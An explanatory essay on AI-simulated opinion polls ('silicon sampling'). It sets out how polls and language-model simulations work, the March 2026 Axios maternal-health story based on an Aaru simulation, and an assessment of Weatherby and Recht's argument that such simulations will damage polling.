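# The Weatherby and Recht essay on AI-simulated opinion polls

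## How a poll works and how an AI simulation of one works

Silicon sampling uses a language model in place of survey respondents. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model answers each question in the role of many people who have been described to it, and whoever runs the simulation reports the totals as a pollster would report survey results. On 6 April 2026 the New York Times published a guest essay by Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arguing that the practice will damage public opinion polling. Their example was a story on the news site Axios that reported simulated findings about maternal health without at first telling readers that nobody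 had been surveyed.

Companies sell such simulations, and some researchers defend them for certain uses. A poll and a silicon sample can produce tables that look the same, so the dispute is largely about how the tables are made.

### Choosing people and weighting their answers

A pollster who wants to learn about a population, such as all adults in the United States, can question only a few thousand people. To guard against an unrepresentative sample, pollsters usually choose people at random, so that selection doesn't depend on who is easy to reach or eager to take part.

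The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, does this with a probability panel, a standing group of respondents whom it recruits by random selection and surveys repeatedly. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes one such survey. Recruitment begins with a Postal Service list of addresses that covers an estimated 90 to 98 percent of the population. Pew draws households at random, posts each one a letter and a small payment, and asks for the adult whose birthday comes next, so that the household doesn't pick whoever is most eager to take part. Members answer online or by telephone and receive $5 to $20 per survey. In the last week of August 2026, Pew invited 5,602 members to a survey, and 5,166 completed it.

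That is a response rate of 92 percent, but it leaves out the earlier stages, where most of the losses occurred. Only 12 percent of the households that Pew approached had answered the recruitment survey. Of the people it then invited to join, 74 percent agreed, and 40 percent of those were still active by August. Multiplying the four rates (0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.92) gives a cumulative response rate of about 3 percent.

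People who answer surveys differ from people who don't, and pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose 60 percent of a sample have a university degree, against 40 percent of the population. The pollster counts each graduate as 40/60, or 0.67 of a person, and everyone else as 60/40, or 1.5. If 70 percent of the graduates and 40 percent of the others favour some law, the raw sample puts support at 58 percent and the weighted sample puts it at 52. Pew weights on a good deal more than education, including age, race, religion, party, internet use and whether and how people voted in 2024, and it trims the most extreme weights. (Whether so much calculation turns a poll into a model too is one of the points in dispute.)

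Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured and can compare with a trustworthy outside figure. If graduates who answer surveys think differently from graduates who don't, counting each graduate who answers as 0.67 of a person does not correct for that difference.

### Sampling error and bias

Even a perfect random sample misses the truth by a little, since it contains some people and not others. Statisticians call this chance error sampling error. They can work out its likely size from the number of people who answered, *n*, and the share who gave a particular answer, *p*:

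margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The formula comes from scoring each respondent 1 for giving the answer and 0 for not giving it. One such score has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true one. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95 percent of cases lie within 1.96 standard errors of the middle.

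If a poll of 1,001 people splits evenly, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and dividing by 1,001 gives about 0.00025. The square root of that is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or a margin of 3.1 percentage points in either direction. About 95 in every 100 such samples would land within 3.1 points of the true figure. An even split gives the largest margin; if 90 percent of the sample agree, it shrinks to 1.9 points. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, a pollster who wants to halve it has to question four times as many people.

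The formula gives a margin of 1.4 points for Pew's 5,166 respondents. Pew reports 1.6 because unequal weights reduce precision somewhat. The margin can be much larger for a subgroup estimate, which is the result for one part of the population, than for the topline, which is the result for everyone. In Pew's survey, the margin for the 252 adults born in 2001 or later was 7.5 points.

Bias is error in one direction that a larger sample does not reduce, and the margin of error formula does not account for it. If half of all adults support a new tax, but 3 percent of supporters answer the pollster and only 2 percent of opponents do, then three supporters respond for every two opponents and the poll shows 60 percent support. Increasing the sample from 1,001 respondents to 100,000 shrinks the margin of error from 3 points to 0.3, but the result is still 60 percent, which is 10 points too high.

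Pollsters argue about opt-in surveys mainly because of the risk of bias. Respondents to these surveys sign themselves up, usually online and for a reward. A Pew Research Center (2026) report on survey-takers who answer at random or dishonestly lists online advertising, self-enrolment and email lists as the usual sources of opt-in respondents. Nobody knows what chance a given adult had of ending up in such a sample, so the margin of error has no firm statistical basis. In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, a May 2026 interview published by Pew Research Center, its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, grants that opt-in polls may come close to probability polls on a question such as presidential approval among all adults. She adds that some probability polls in recent elections were far off because of poor weighting. But opt-in polls have gone wrong on young adults and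 on rare traits such as military service, and she describes respondents who rush through for the money and tend to answer "yes". Even a few such respondents can distort the results. If 3 percent of a sample say yes to everything, a trait that 1 percent of people have will appear in about 4 percent.

### Why pollsters looked for substitutes

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) estimate in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and finish the interview, which is lower than Pew's 3 percent response rate. At 1 percent, a poll of 1,001 people takes about 100,000 attempts. Each attempt costs money, which helps explain why a provider cited by Tewari in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

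In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Pew's president, Michael Dimock (2026), denies that polls have got worse. But he thinks the rapidly rising cost of good polls has made them scarcer relative to cheap opt-in ones, and that some states and localities now lack reliable figures. These conditions make a method that needs no respondents appealing.

### The steps of a silicon sample

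Morris and his co-authors work with Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in how simulations perform. They have published their full procedure, including the prompts, which makes it a convenient guide to how to run a simulation.

An AI simulation starts with personas, which are descriptions (age, sex, education, party and so on) of the people the model will play. Each simulated person is called a synthetic respondent. A researcher can copy the traits of people who once took a survey, or draw them from census data. Morris and colleagues drew the anonymous records of 1,000 adult citizens from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey. Those records contain no political information, so the team trained statistical models on about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to guess each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view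 of their own finances and main source of news.

Next comes the prompt, the text that the model receives. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tried three ways of conveying a persona: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short autobiography, and as a plain instruction to pretend. An invented prompt of the last sort might read:

> You are a 52-year-old white woman in a small town in Ohio. You finished high school and drive a school bus. Your household brings in about $58,000 a year. You call yourself a moderate, lean Republican, and voted in 2024. A pollster asks: "Would you support or oppose a higher fuel tax if the money went to repairing rural roads?" Reply with one of these and nothing else: Support, Oppose, Don't know.

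Real prompts are often longer. One in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) also has the model reason through each trait before it answers. Their 2026 prompt adds that people should say "don't know" 18 to 35 percent of the time on obscure policy questions. Some of a silicon sample's output therefore comes from what its makers already knew about polls.

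Then the researcher collects the answers. The simplest way is to take one reply from each persona, as an interviewer would. The researcher can also ask the model how likely the person is to give each answer, or read the likelihoods from the model's own calculations. Santurkar and colleagues used this last method. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they looked up the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to one. If "A" had 0.30 and "B" had 0.20, the rescaled figures would be 0.60 and 0.40.

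This choice can greatly change the result. Suppose 60 percent of the real people who fit the bus driver's description support the fuel tax. A thousand calls that each return the most likely answer will show 100 percent support, while a thousand accurate probability estimates will average 60 percent. Tewari writes that a model's randomness makes it reply differently when someone repeats a question. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found far less variety than this suggests, with all 50 repeated calls returning the same answer in 57 percent of the pairings of a persona with a question. Morris and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of single answers.

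In the last step, the researcher averages the results across the personas, weighting them to census figures, as pollsters do with human respondents. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, from November 2026, uses the same design on a larger scale. It has 1,000 personas for each state, drawn from a table that divides the population into 21 million cells, and OpenAI's GPT-6 supplies the vote probabilities.

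In a human poll, going from 500 respondents to 5,000 cuts sampling error by about two thirds. When Morris and colleagues made the same increase with synthetic respondents, which cost very little to add, their average error on the topline only fell from 6.8 points to 6.7. Nearly all of the error was bias from the language model and from the guessed political attitudes, and adding personas didn't reduce it because the new ones had the same bias.

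Builders have therefore tried to improve the simulated respondents as well as add more of them. One approach is the digital twin, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines as a language model combined with rich information about one particular person, so that the model mimics that person rather than a type. Companies use the term loosely, and the title of Verasight's June report applies it to personas from census records. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) offers data for building twins of more than 2,000 people, who each answered over 500 questions. More detail doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that twins did a poor job of estimating the public mood.

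A model's training text ends at a certain date, so a researcher may also paste more recent news into the prompt. When Morris and colleagues tried this, it mostly backfired because the model treated the news briefing as an instruction about how everybody should answer, and the personas' answers converged. Morris and colleagues also averaged the answers of two companies' models, hoping the errors would cancel out. The overall error hardly changed, which suggests that the two models err in the same direction.

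### Where the method and its name came from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*, a 2022 preprint that the journal *Political Analysis* published in February 2023. The team of political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, also from 2022, tried a similar idea on classic laboratory experiments, with little more than a title and a surname to distinguish the simulated participants.

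Sampling, in the original sense, was meant to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the country. A model that learned from their text will give skewed answers if a researcher simply asks it how Americans vote. Argyle and colleagues split the question into two parts, how people of each background vote and how common each background is. If V is a vote and B is a person's background, the overall vote is the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backgrounds. GPT-3 gets P(B) wrong, so the researchers replaced it with the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, and used the model only for P(V | B). The result then depends on whether the model gets P(V | B) right, a quality they named algorithmic fidelity.

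To test it they wrote a first-person backstory for each ANES respondent, had GPT-3 continue it with a vote, and compared the result with the vote that the person had reported. *Out of One, Many* (2022) gives these Republican shares of the two-party vote:

| Election | GPT-3 | ANES respondents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | −1.3 points |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | −4.5 points |
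| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | +6.0 points |

The simulated vote matched the vote each person reported in 85 to 89 percent of cases. The backstories included party and ideology, from which almost anyone could guess most votes, so the result is less striking than it would otherwise be for a program that nobody built to study voters. The match was weak for independents, for whom those clues are missing. The table also shows that the overall result can be wrong even when most individual guesses are right. If the 11 to 15 percent of guesses that are wrong mostly favor one candidate, they shift the total, as they did by 6 points in 2020.

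In another of the paper's studies, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and 2,873 people judged these alongside lists written by humans. They thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists. The simulated side of the study cost $29.

These results are dated because GPT-3 had not gone through the later training, much of it on human feedback, that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant and that commercial models now receive. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, compared six open models with and without such training as stand-ins for human populations. The uses have also changed since Argyle and colleagues recommended silicon samples for exploring hypotheses before a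 researcher pays for human subjects. They cautioned that fidelity to a group does not mean that a model can simulate a specific individual.

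## The Axios maternal health story of March 2026

In March 2026 Heartland Forward, a non-profit policy organisation in Bentonville, Arkansas, launched a campaign and published a plan to halve the American maternal mortality rate within five years. For the launch, it commissioned a silicon sample from Aaru, a start-up that uses AI agents in place of survey respondents. Heartland Forward released the results on 19 March, and Axios reported one of them the same day.

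### The topline sheet

According to Heartland Forward's short topline sheet, *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), 88 percent of Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem, but only 43.6 percent know that the rate is higher in the United States than in comparable countries. Support is 78.8 percent for more federal funding, 79.2 percent for paid maternity leave from employers, and 75.7 percent for longer coverage after a birth under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Support for each measure is at least two thirds in all of the "15 geographies" that Aaru simulated. Trust is much lower, at 52.6 percent for physicians and 52.1 percent for nurses.

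The campaign's policy paper, Heartland Forward's *Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies America* (2026), also recommends wider insurance coverage and paid leave. Advocacy groups often publish polls that favour their own proposals, and real respondents might well have favoured these. A sceptical reader would normally check how the sponsor worded the questions, but the sheet doesn't give any of the wording. It also omits the answer options, the number of synthetic respondents (beyond "thousands"), the models used, the dates of the simulation, any margin of error and any comparison with real people's answers.

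Another group, Center Forward, released a women's health survey the same day. Its *Women's Health Topline* (2026) begins with the sample (1,206 registered voters), the interview dates (12 to 16 January) and the margin of error (3.2 points). It then gives the questions and notes which lists of answers the pollsters shuffled. The press release, *New Poll* (2026), names the two firms that conducted the interviews.

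Heartland Forward explains at the end of its own sheet that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". A reader could infer from this that nobody had answered any questions, but Heartland Forward never says so directly. The same passage calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" and its approach "not subject to a range of factors like bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects". Simulations do avoid fatigue and interviewer effects, but the claim about bias is wrong, because nearly all of the error in Verasight's tests of synthetic respondents was bias.

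Some of the results concern experience or knowledge rather than opinion. Nearly 60 percent of the synthetic respondents reported that they or someone close to them had had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, and in rural areas the figure was 67.7 percent. Synthetic respondents have no pregnancies or relatives, so the 60 percent is a model's prediction of how many Americans would report such an experience. The 43.6 percent is a similar prediction about what people know. Heartland Forward's press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), turned the first prediction into the claim that "Nearly 60% of Americans report direct or secondhand experience".

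Near the end, the release does disclose the method, calling it a "large-scale simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". This is contradictory, since Aaru surveyed no adults. The same paragraph mentions "oversamples" in nine Southern states. In a poll, an oversample means extra interviews with a small group to reduce its sampling error, but extra simulated Southerners add no new information about the South. The release also defines the 15 groups by race, gender, insurance and education as well as geography, so they can't all be the "geographies" of the topline sheet.

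### From the sheet to the story

Axios based its story, *Olivia Walton*, on a telephone interview with Walton, who founded Heartland Forward's maternal health centre. Most of it covers her proposals for states and employers. One sentence relies on the simulation, reporting that new findings by Aaru "show that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". Walton then says that "A national effort would be less well received", so she may have used the simulation for the campaign's strategy as well as its publicity.

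The topline sheet doesn't mention people's own doctors. It lists physicians and nurses as trusted "messengers", so the question was presumably about whom people would believe on maternal health. That is different from trust in one's own doctor, since a woman may trust the doctor who delivered her children and ignore physicians who speak for a campaign. Axios follows its sentence with an unattributed quotation about clinical expertise and "state-level channels" that isn't in the sheet either. It may have had a fuller report that included the words "their own", but readers can't tell without the question.

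The word "majority" depends on shares that are 2.6 percentage points above 50 percent for physicians and 2.1 points above for nurses. If 52.6 percent of 1,001 randomly chosen people had said they trusted physicians, the margin of error would have been 3.1 points. The true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 49.5 to 55.7 percent, and a careful reporter would have written "about half". To keep that whole range above 50 percent, a pollster would need a margin smaller than 2.6 points, which requires a sample of about 1,420 people. For nurses, the sample would need to be about 2,170.

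Aaru simulated "thousands" of individuals, but the formula accounts only for sampling error, and Heartland Forward published nothing from which a reader could estimate the simulation's bias. Aaru's system may do better than Verasight's, but if it was off by the same 6.7 points, the true share could be 46 or 59 percent.

Heartland Forward also writes that majorities "in every audience" trust physicians and nurses. Since the national figure is 52.6 percent, no group is more than 2.6 points below the country as a whole. A human poll would rarely produce such even results. If exactly 52.6 percent of each of 15 groups trusted physicians, a poll of 500 people per group would show all 15 above half only about one time in seven, because sampling error would usually push at least one below. A simulation can remove this noise by including as many synthetic respondents per group as its makers like,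 so the evenness is weak evidence that real groups agree.

### The editor's note and a second story

Axios later changed the story. It inserted "an AI simulation research firm" after Aaru's name and added a one-sentence editor's note at the bottom describing this change. The rest of the sentence about trust still refers to "new findings" that "show" what "a majority of people" trust. Readers now learn what kind of company Aaru is, but not that it didn't survey any people. Some could easily assume that the firm studies AI simulations and had also run a poll.

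The note is undated, but Axios must have added it by 6 April, because Weatherby and Recht mention it in their essay. A blog post from the next day, *What is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026), reproduces the passage. In *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, an April article on the technology site Futurism, Tangermann writes that the correction happened "last month", meaning March.

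On 31 March, Axios published a second story that used the simulation, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026). It cites the non-profit as saying that 88 percent of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue, and cites "Heartland's data" as showing that more than two thirds support federal funding, Medicaid expansion and paid family leave. It mentions neither Aaru nor simulation, and in May it still had no editor's note. If Futurism has the month right, Axios corrected its first story on or before 31 March. The second story is arguably more misleading than the first, because it gives a precise percentage of Americans and doesn't name Aaru, which readers could have looked up.

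In August, the press release on Heartland Forward's website also still called the exercise a poll, and its paragraph on method was unchanged (Heartland Forward, 2026). *Maternal Health Poll Key Findings*, the organization's page introducing the results, refers to "a new national poll" without mentioning that Aaru simulated it.

### Who noticed first

Weatherby and Recht made the episode widely known, but the polling site FiftyPlusOne, or 50+1, had objected at least a week earlier. In *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), the site wrote that the Axios story had appeared "last week", which dates the post to the week after 19 March. The site explained that Aaru had questioned artificial agents and announced that 50+1 would exclude such results from its polling averages. The post doesn't mention an editor's note, and the note doesn't indicate who alerted Axios, so it's unclear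 whether the post contributed to the correction.

The post quotes two figures, 88 percent and 43.6 percent, that don't appear in the Walton interview. They can't have come from the second Axios story, which ran later and contains only the first figure. The post's wording matches Heartland Forward's topline sheet exactly, so 50+1 evidently took them from the sheet and treated it as the survey Axios had reported.

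50+1 also cited a survey from the same days by a pollster called the Public Sentiment Institute. (50+1 dates it to "Monday, March 21", but 21 March 2026 was a Saturday.) The institute had questioned 373 people online and added 114 AI agents, which made up 23 percent of the combined sample of 487.

Mixing human and simulated answers can shift a result without making it look unusual. If 50 percent of the people supported a proposal and 70 percent of the agents did, the combined figure would be 54.7 percent. The combined sample would also look more precise than it was. The margin of error for 373 people is at least 5.1 points, but anyone who used the combined total of 487 would get 4.4, even though the agents' answers added no new information about the public. Readers who know the method can disregard a wholly simulated survey, but to disregard only the simulated part of a mixed one, they would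 need the pollster to publish the human answers separately.

### The survey of people in July

Four months after the simulation, the campaign paid for a survey of people. KAConsulting, the firm of Kellyanne Conway, a Republican pollster and former adviser to Donald Trump, questioned 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 16 July 2026. This time Axios' *Poll* included a paragraph on method, giving the sample size, dates and 3-point margin of error. It reports that 77 percent thought maternal health in America needed to improve and that 13 of the 15 policies tested had at least 80 percent support. Femtech Insider's *Poll finds broad bipartisan support for maternal healthcare* adds that about 60 percent said they worried about such things as having a healthy pregnancy or getting prenatal care.

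It is tempting to use the July survey to mark the March simulation right or wrong, but the two differ in too many ways:

| | March simulation | July survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Synthetic respondents standing in for US adults | 1,001 registered voters |
| When | Published 19 March; date of simulation not given | 12 to 16 July |
| General question | 88% call maternal mortality a serious problem | 77% say maternal health needs to improve |
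| Coverage after birth | 75.7% support extended Medicaid coverage | 83% support a full year of health coverage |
| Margin of error | None given | 3 points |

The closest match is the question on coverage after a birth, where the results are about 7 points apart. Simulation error might explain the gap, but so might several other things. Registered voters are not the same population as all adults. Medicaid is a government programme with committed opponents, while "health coverage" could mean private insurance. Opinion may also have moved between March and July. Context can matter a lot too. In the July survey, the share of respondents who thought that maternal health needed to improve rose from 77 to 86 percent after they received some facts about maternal deaths, a larger change than the 7-point gap. To test the simulation properly, Heartland Forward would have had to ask a sample of adults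 Aaru's exact questions in March.

The only figure the two have in common, 88 percent, matches by coincidence. In July, it measured support for telehealth and specialist care in high-risk pregnancies. The press reported no July results on trust in doctors, so the sentence in the original Axios story remains unchecked.

The 83 percent figure comes from Motherly's *Maternal deaths are mostly preventable*, an article based on an interview with Walton. It reports that the July poll was the first time she had been able to put a number on the public's agreement. The paraphrase may be loose, but the remark is odd because the March press release had already put numbers on a "rare and powerful national consensus". Motherly also disagrees with Axios about whose opinions changed most when respondents heard the facts. Axios reports rises of 21 points among Republican women and 17 among Trump voters.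 Motherly reports that Democrats moved fastest, from 65 to 78 percent, a rise of only 13 points.

Heartland Forward has since published another poll, *85% of Voters in Ten Heartland States Want More State Investment* (2026), on 2 December. The web page that presents the results, *Maternal & Child Health Center for Policy & Practice*, describes the respondents as likely voters and gives figures for individual states, including 91 percent support in Arkansas for more investment. It doesn't give the number of respondents or the method the pollster used to reach them.

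## Weatherby and Recht's case against silicon sampling

Leif Weatherby directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University. Benjamin Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. On his blog, arg min, Recht posted notes in the autumn of 2026 on a graduate seminar he was teaching about forecasting. Weatherby and Recht had argued with election forecasters before they criticized silicon sampling, and that earlier dispute affects how convincing their later argument is.

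The New York Times ran their essay under the headline *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, though at least one news aggregator used a different headline. Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, and "for good" is stronger than the ending Tangermann quotes, where Weatherby and Recht write that without a change of course "our understanding of society might become artificial, too".

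Pieced together from the passages that Tangermann and others quote or paraphrase, the argument has five steps:

1. A poll has value only as a summary of what actual people believe.
2. Good polling is expensive and slow, which makes simulation tempting.
3. Pollsters' modelling choices already shape their results, and simulation adds the AI model's own biases.
4. Published simulations can influence public opinion instead of reporting it.
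5. The result will be distrust of polls, and fiction that passes for knowledge.

### Why a poll needs people

Polling data has value, in the words that Tangermann quotes, "insofar as it summarizes the beliefs and opinions of actual humans". The best reason to agree is that a pollster who asks 1,000 adults about a new law may get an answer that nobody expected, whereas a language model has only its training text and its prompt to go on. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the forecaster Nate Silver's site, distinguishes polling, which collects data, from silicon sampling, which "produces no new data".

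Fintan Smith, co-founder of the polling start-up Convergent Opinion, doubts that a model could predict how voters would react if the main party leaders put on chicken costumes and ran around Westminster smacking people in the face, because nothing in its training resembles such an event. He gave this deliberately silly example to Key (2026) for the New Statesman article *It's kind of like magic*.

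Companies that sell simulations can object that Weatherby and Recht exaggerate when they call Aaru's findings "made up" and write that "No people were involved in the creation of these opinions". Ben Warner, co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, describes his task as taking a large amount of data on, say, 5,000 people and predicting how they would respond to another question. Such a prediction does use people's real beliefs, but they are beliefs about other matters, such as taxes and schools, and summarizing them is not the same as summarizing what people think about nurses.

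The premise also does not rule out uses in which nobody presents the output as public opinion. The blog post *What is a public opinion poll without the public* agrees with Weatherby and Recht about published polls, but predicts that language models will be useful for designing surveys and checking them before people take them.

### Cost and speed

Weatherby and Recht write that companies hope to simulate answers "at a small fraction of the cost and time required for traditional polling". This is the least disputed part of their case, since the companies advertise it themselves. According to Tangermann, the essay also cites the hundreds of millions of dollars that Aaru and similar companies are raising, and partnerships with Stanford University and the polling company Gallup.

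But a low price isn't a fault. Some American states and localities have no reliable polls, so the alternative to a cheap simulation may be no figure at all. Whether a rough figure is better than none depends on how rough it is, which can't be judged from its price.

Weatherby and Recht also generalize too broadly about the polling methods that silicon sampling competes with. "Phone polling has become exponentially harder," they write. "Web polling is too uncertain." They may be repeating the industry's sales pitch more than giving their own view, but "web polling" still covers both opt-in surveys and randomly recruited panels such as Pew's. A reader who took both sentences at face value might well conclude that pollsters need a substitute.

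### Modelling choices and the model's own bias

Pollsters supply much of the support for the claim that modelling shapes results. Charlotte Swasey, who has been a pollster for ten years, explains in *Polling has become a playground for grifters, liars, and frauds* (2026) that pollsters who use web panels have to decide in advance what the electorate will look like, down to how many people of each demographic to sample. Weighting can't easily correct for the fact that panel members are the sort of people who sign up to take polls.

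Such decisions can change who appears to be winning. Suppose 60 percent of voters under 45 and 45 percent of older voters back a candidate. A pollster who expects the younger group to cast 40 percent of the votes will put the candidate at 51 percent. A pollster who has the same interviews but expects the younger group to cast 30 percent will put the candidate at 49.5 percent.

*All polls are models now* (2026), published on the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris's website, attributes this reliance on modelling to the collapse in response rates over the past 20 years. Its examples include Pew's panel and the New York Times/Siena poll. The Times/Siena poll used to rely mainly on careful sampling, such as choosing respondents by their registered or predicted party, but it recently adopted a much more model-heavy weighting procedure called "energy balancing".

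There is also evidence for the other half of the premise. Smith, of Pew, reports that digital twins are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith adds that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. According to Key, Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that training on human feedback moved models' answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

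These biases may also be harder to average away than pollsters' mistakes. Pollsters weight their samples in different ways, so some of their errors cancel out, but companies whose simulations run on the same few commercial models will tend to repeat the same errors. When Morris, Leff and Enns averaged two companies' models, it barely helped.

The obvious objection is that if every poll is partly a model, a simulation only goes further down a road that pollsters have already taken. Recht comes close to agreeing. In *Polls Without People* (2026), Recht describes a standard technique, survey calibration, in which statisticians first predict everyone's answers and then use a survey to correct the prediction:

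estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (actual answer − predicted answer) among the people surveyed

Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of adults support a law. It also predicts 60 percent for the people in the survey, but only 52 percent of them support the law. The correction is minus 8 points, which lowers the estimate to 52 percent. Recht remarks that anyone who really believes in the model can throw the correction away. That leaves a silicon sample that nobody checks against new interviews, and in this example the estimate would stay at 60 percent.

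The formula suggests an answer to the objection. Respondents can still contradict a pollster's expectations, however heavily the pollster weights their answers. That correction may be wrong if the respondents are untypical, but it comes from outside the model.

*What is a public opinion poll without the public* paraphrases the essay as claiming that simulation magnifies the problem of bias. That depends on which poll the simulation is compared with, because a simulation doesn't necessarily have more total bias than a poll. A simulation can't lose respondents who refuse to take part, although its model may have learned from surveys that lost respondents this way. A good simulation could be more accurate than a bad opt-in poll, but only tests against better data can show how often that happens.

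### Influence on opinion

Tangermann quotes Weatherby and Recht as warning of a power to "influence public opinion itself, rather than merely to report what the public thinks". He quotes only part of their sentence, which may have referred to heavily modelled polls of people as well as simulations.

The worry is plausible because people take cues from what they believe others think. In *Off to the Races* (2026), Recht retells a story from his seminar about someone who began to think Zohran Mamdani had a chance of becoming mayor of New York only after reputable polls measured his growing support. Advocacy groups count on a similar effect when they publish polls. For example, Heartland Forward presented its simulated results as a national consensus. If legislators act on a consensus that exists only in a model's output, the simulation will have changed policy without anyone asking the public.

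The Mamdani story is about polls of people, however, so this influence isn't unique to simulations. Recht extends the point to forecasts of every kind in *Beyond the Forecast* (2026), where he raises "the self-fulfilling property of prediction" and suggests that writing a forecast down is the first step to making it happen. A voter who reacts to an accurate poll or simulation is at least reacting to something true about other voters, so the harm depends largely on how often simulations are wrong and whether readers know they are looking at one.

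The case also depends on the simulated polls being published. Key points out that a company or campaign that relies on a simulation in private suffers the consequences of a mistake itself, in a failed product or a lost election. That defence doesn't cover a government, whose mistakes affect everyone else.

### The principle and the predictions

Weatherby and Recht's claim that there is no poll without people is a matter of principle, so no test of accuracy could refute it. If a simulation put support for a tax at 52 percent, and officials then asked every adult in the country and got the same figure, the simulation would, on their view, be a correct prediction but still not a poll. Recht can therefore concede that language models are "excellent" at prediction, as he does in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), without giving up the principle.

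But the principle does not show that simulations are useless or harmful. A company could accept it, call its product a forecast and keep selling it. Joseph Wright, co-founder of the simulation start-up Semilattice, told Key that firms like his will have to keep proving their accuracy until people rely on simulations as readily as on weather forecasts, which they have seen come true most of the time. The comparison works up to a point, but anyone can check a weather forecast for free the next day, whereas a simulated figure for trust in nurses goes unchecked unless somebody pays to ask people.

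Weatherby and Recht also predict that simulations will "sow distrust", and they write that "Pure fictions are on the brink of being treated as scientific and political knowledge". These two dangers conflict, since a public that had stopped believing polls would not mistake a simulated one for knowledge. Both could still happen if readers believed a result and later learned it was simulated, or if officials trusted simulations that voters did not.

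The two Axios stories are clear cases of a simulation being mistaken for knowledge. Beyond them, Key's reporting offers mixed evidence. Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant is building synthetic respondents to help canvassers in a British mayoral election, told her that there is "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work because the method lacks credibility. But she also cites a Spectator report that Morgan McSweeney, then Downing Street chief of staff, had been experimenting with synthetic voters.

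The prediction of distrust is harder to judge from events, because trust in polls can fall for many reasons. Recht mentions scammers who publish fake polls for fun, and he thinks people are used to polls being badly wrong. Newspapers also kept publishing polls after two earlier failures. The Literary Digest's straw polls failed in 1936 after decades of success, and the sampling methods that replaced them wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman in 1948. Experiments in which readers see simulated poll results could separate the effect of AI from other causes of distrust, but predicting that polling will never recover would require much more evidence.

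### The earlier quarrel over election forecasts

Weatherby and Recht had attacked ordinary polls in an article on the 2024 presidential election, calling 2024 "the year the election forecasters gave up". On the eve of the vote, the New York Times average had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris within a point of each other in six swing states, and Nate Silver gave each candidate exactly a 50 percent chance. Trump then won every swing state. Weatherby and Recht argued that low response rates, and the "statistical corrections" pollsters use to make up for them, had turned polling into "a special kind of obfuscated punditry" and made it useless. They wrote that the industry needed "a tear-down", and Recht added in the comments that anyone who can't randomly sample "shouldn't survey".

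Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who builds election forecasts, replied in March 2025. He argued that a 50 percent forecast is still a forecast, just as it is when the National Weather Service puts the chance of rain at 50 percent. Forecasters had also warned that either candidate might win all the swing states, so they hadn't promised a narrow result.

That warning is consistent with a prediction of a tie, because polls tend to miss in the same direction in many states at once, and a single error of a few points can tip all seven swing states together. If the states were seven separate coin tosses, one candidate or the other would win all of them only once in 64 elections. Before the vote, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight calculated that if the polls repeated their 2020 error, Trump would take all seven states and 312 electoral votes, which is what he won. An error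 of 4 points the other way would have given Harris all seven and 319 electoral votes.

Gelman called surveys "pretty good" and wrote, "There's a big difference between imperfect and 'useless.'" He estimated that the 2024 polls were off by about 2 percentage points, no worse than was typical when every household had a landline. He also denied that there had ever been a golden age of random samples. Gallup's early polls filled quotas of different kinds of people, which requires the same sort of assumptions as weighting does today. He wrote that a poll's real margin of error has always been roughly twice the stated one, because of errors other than sampling error.

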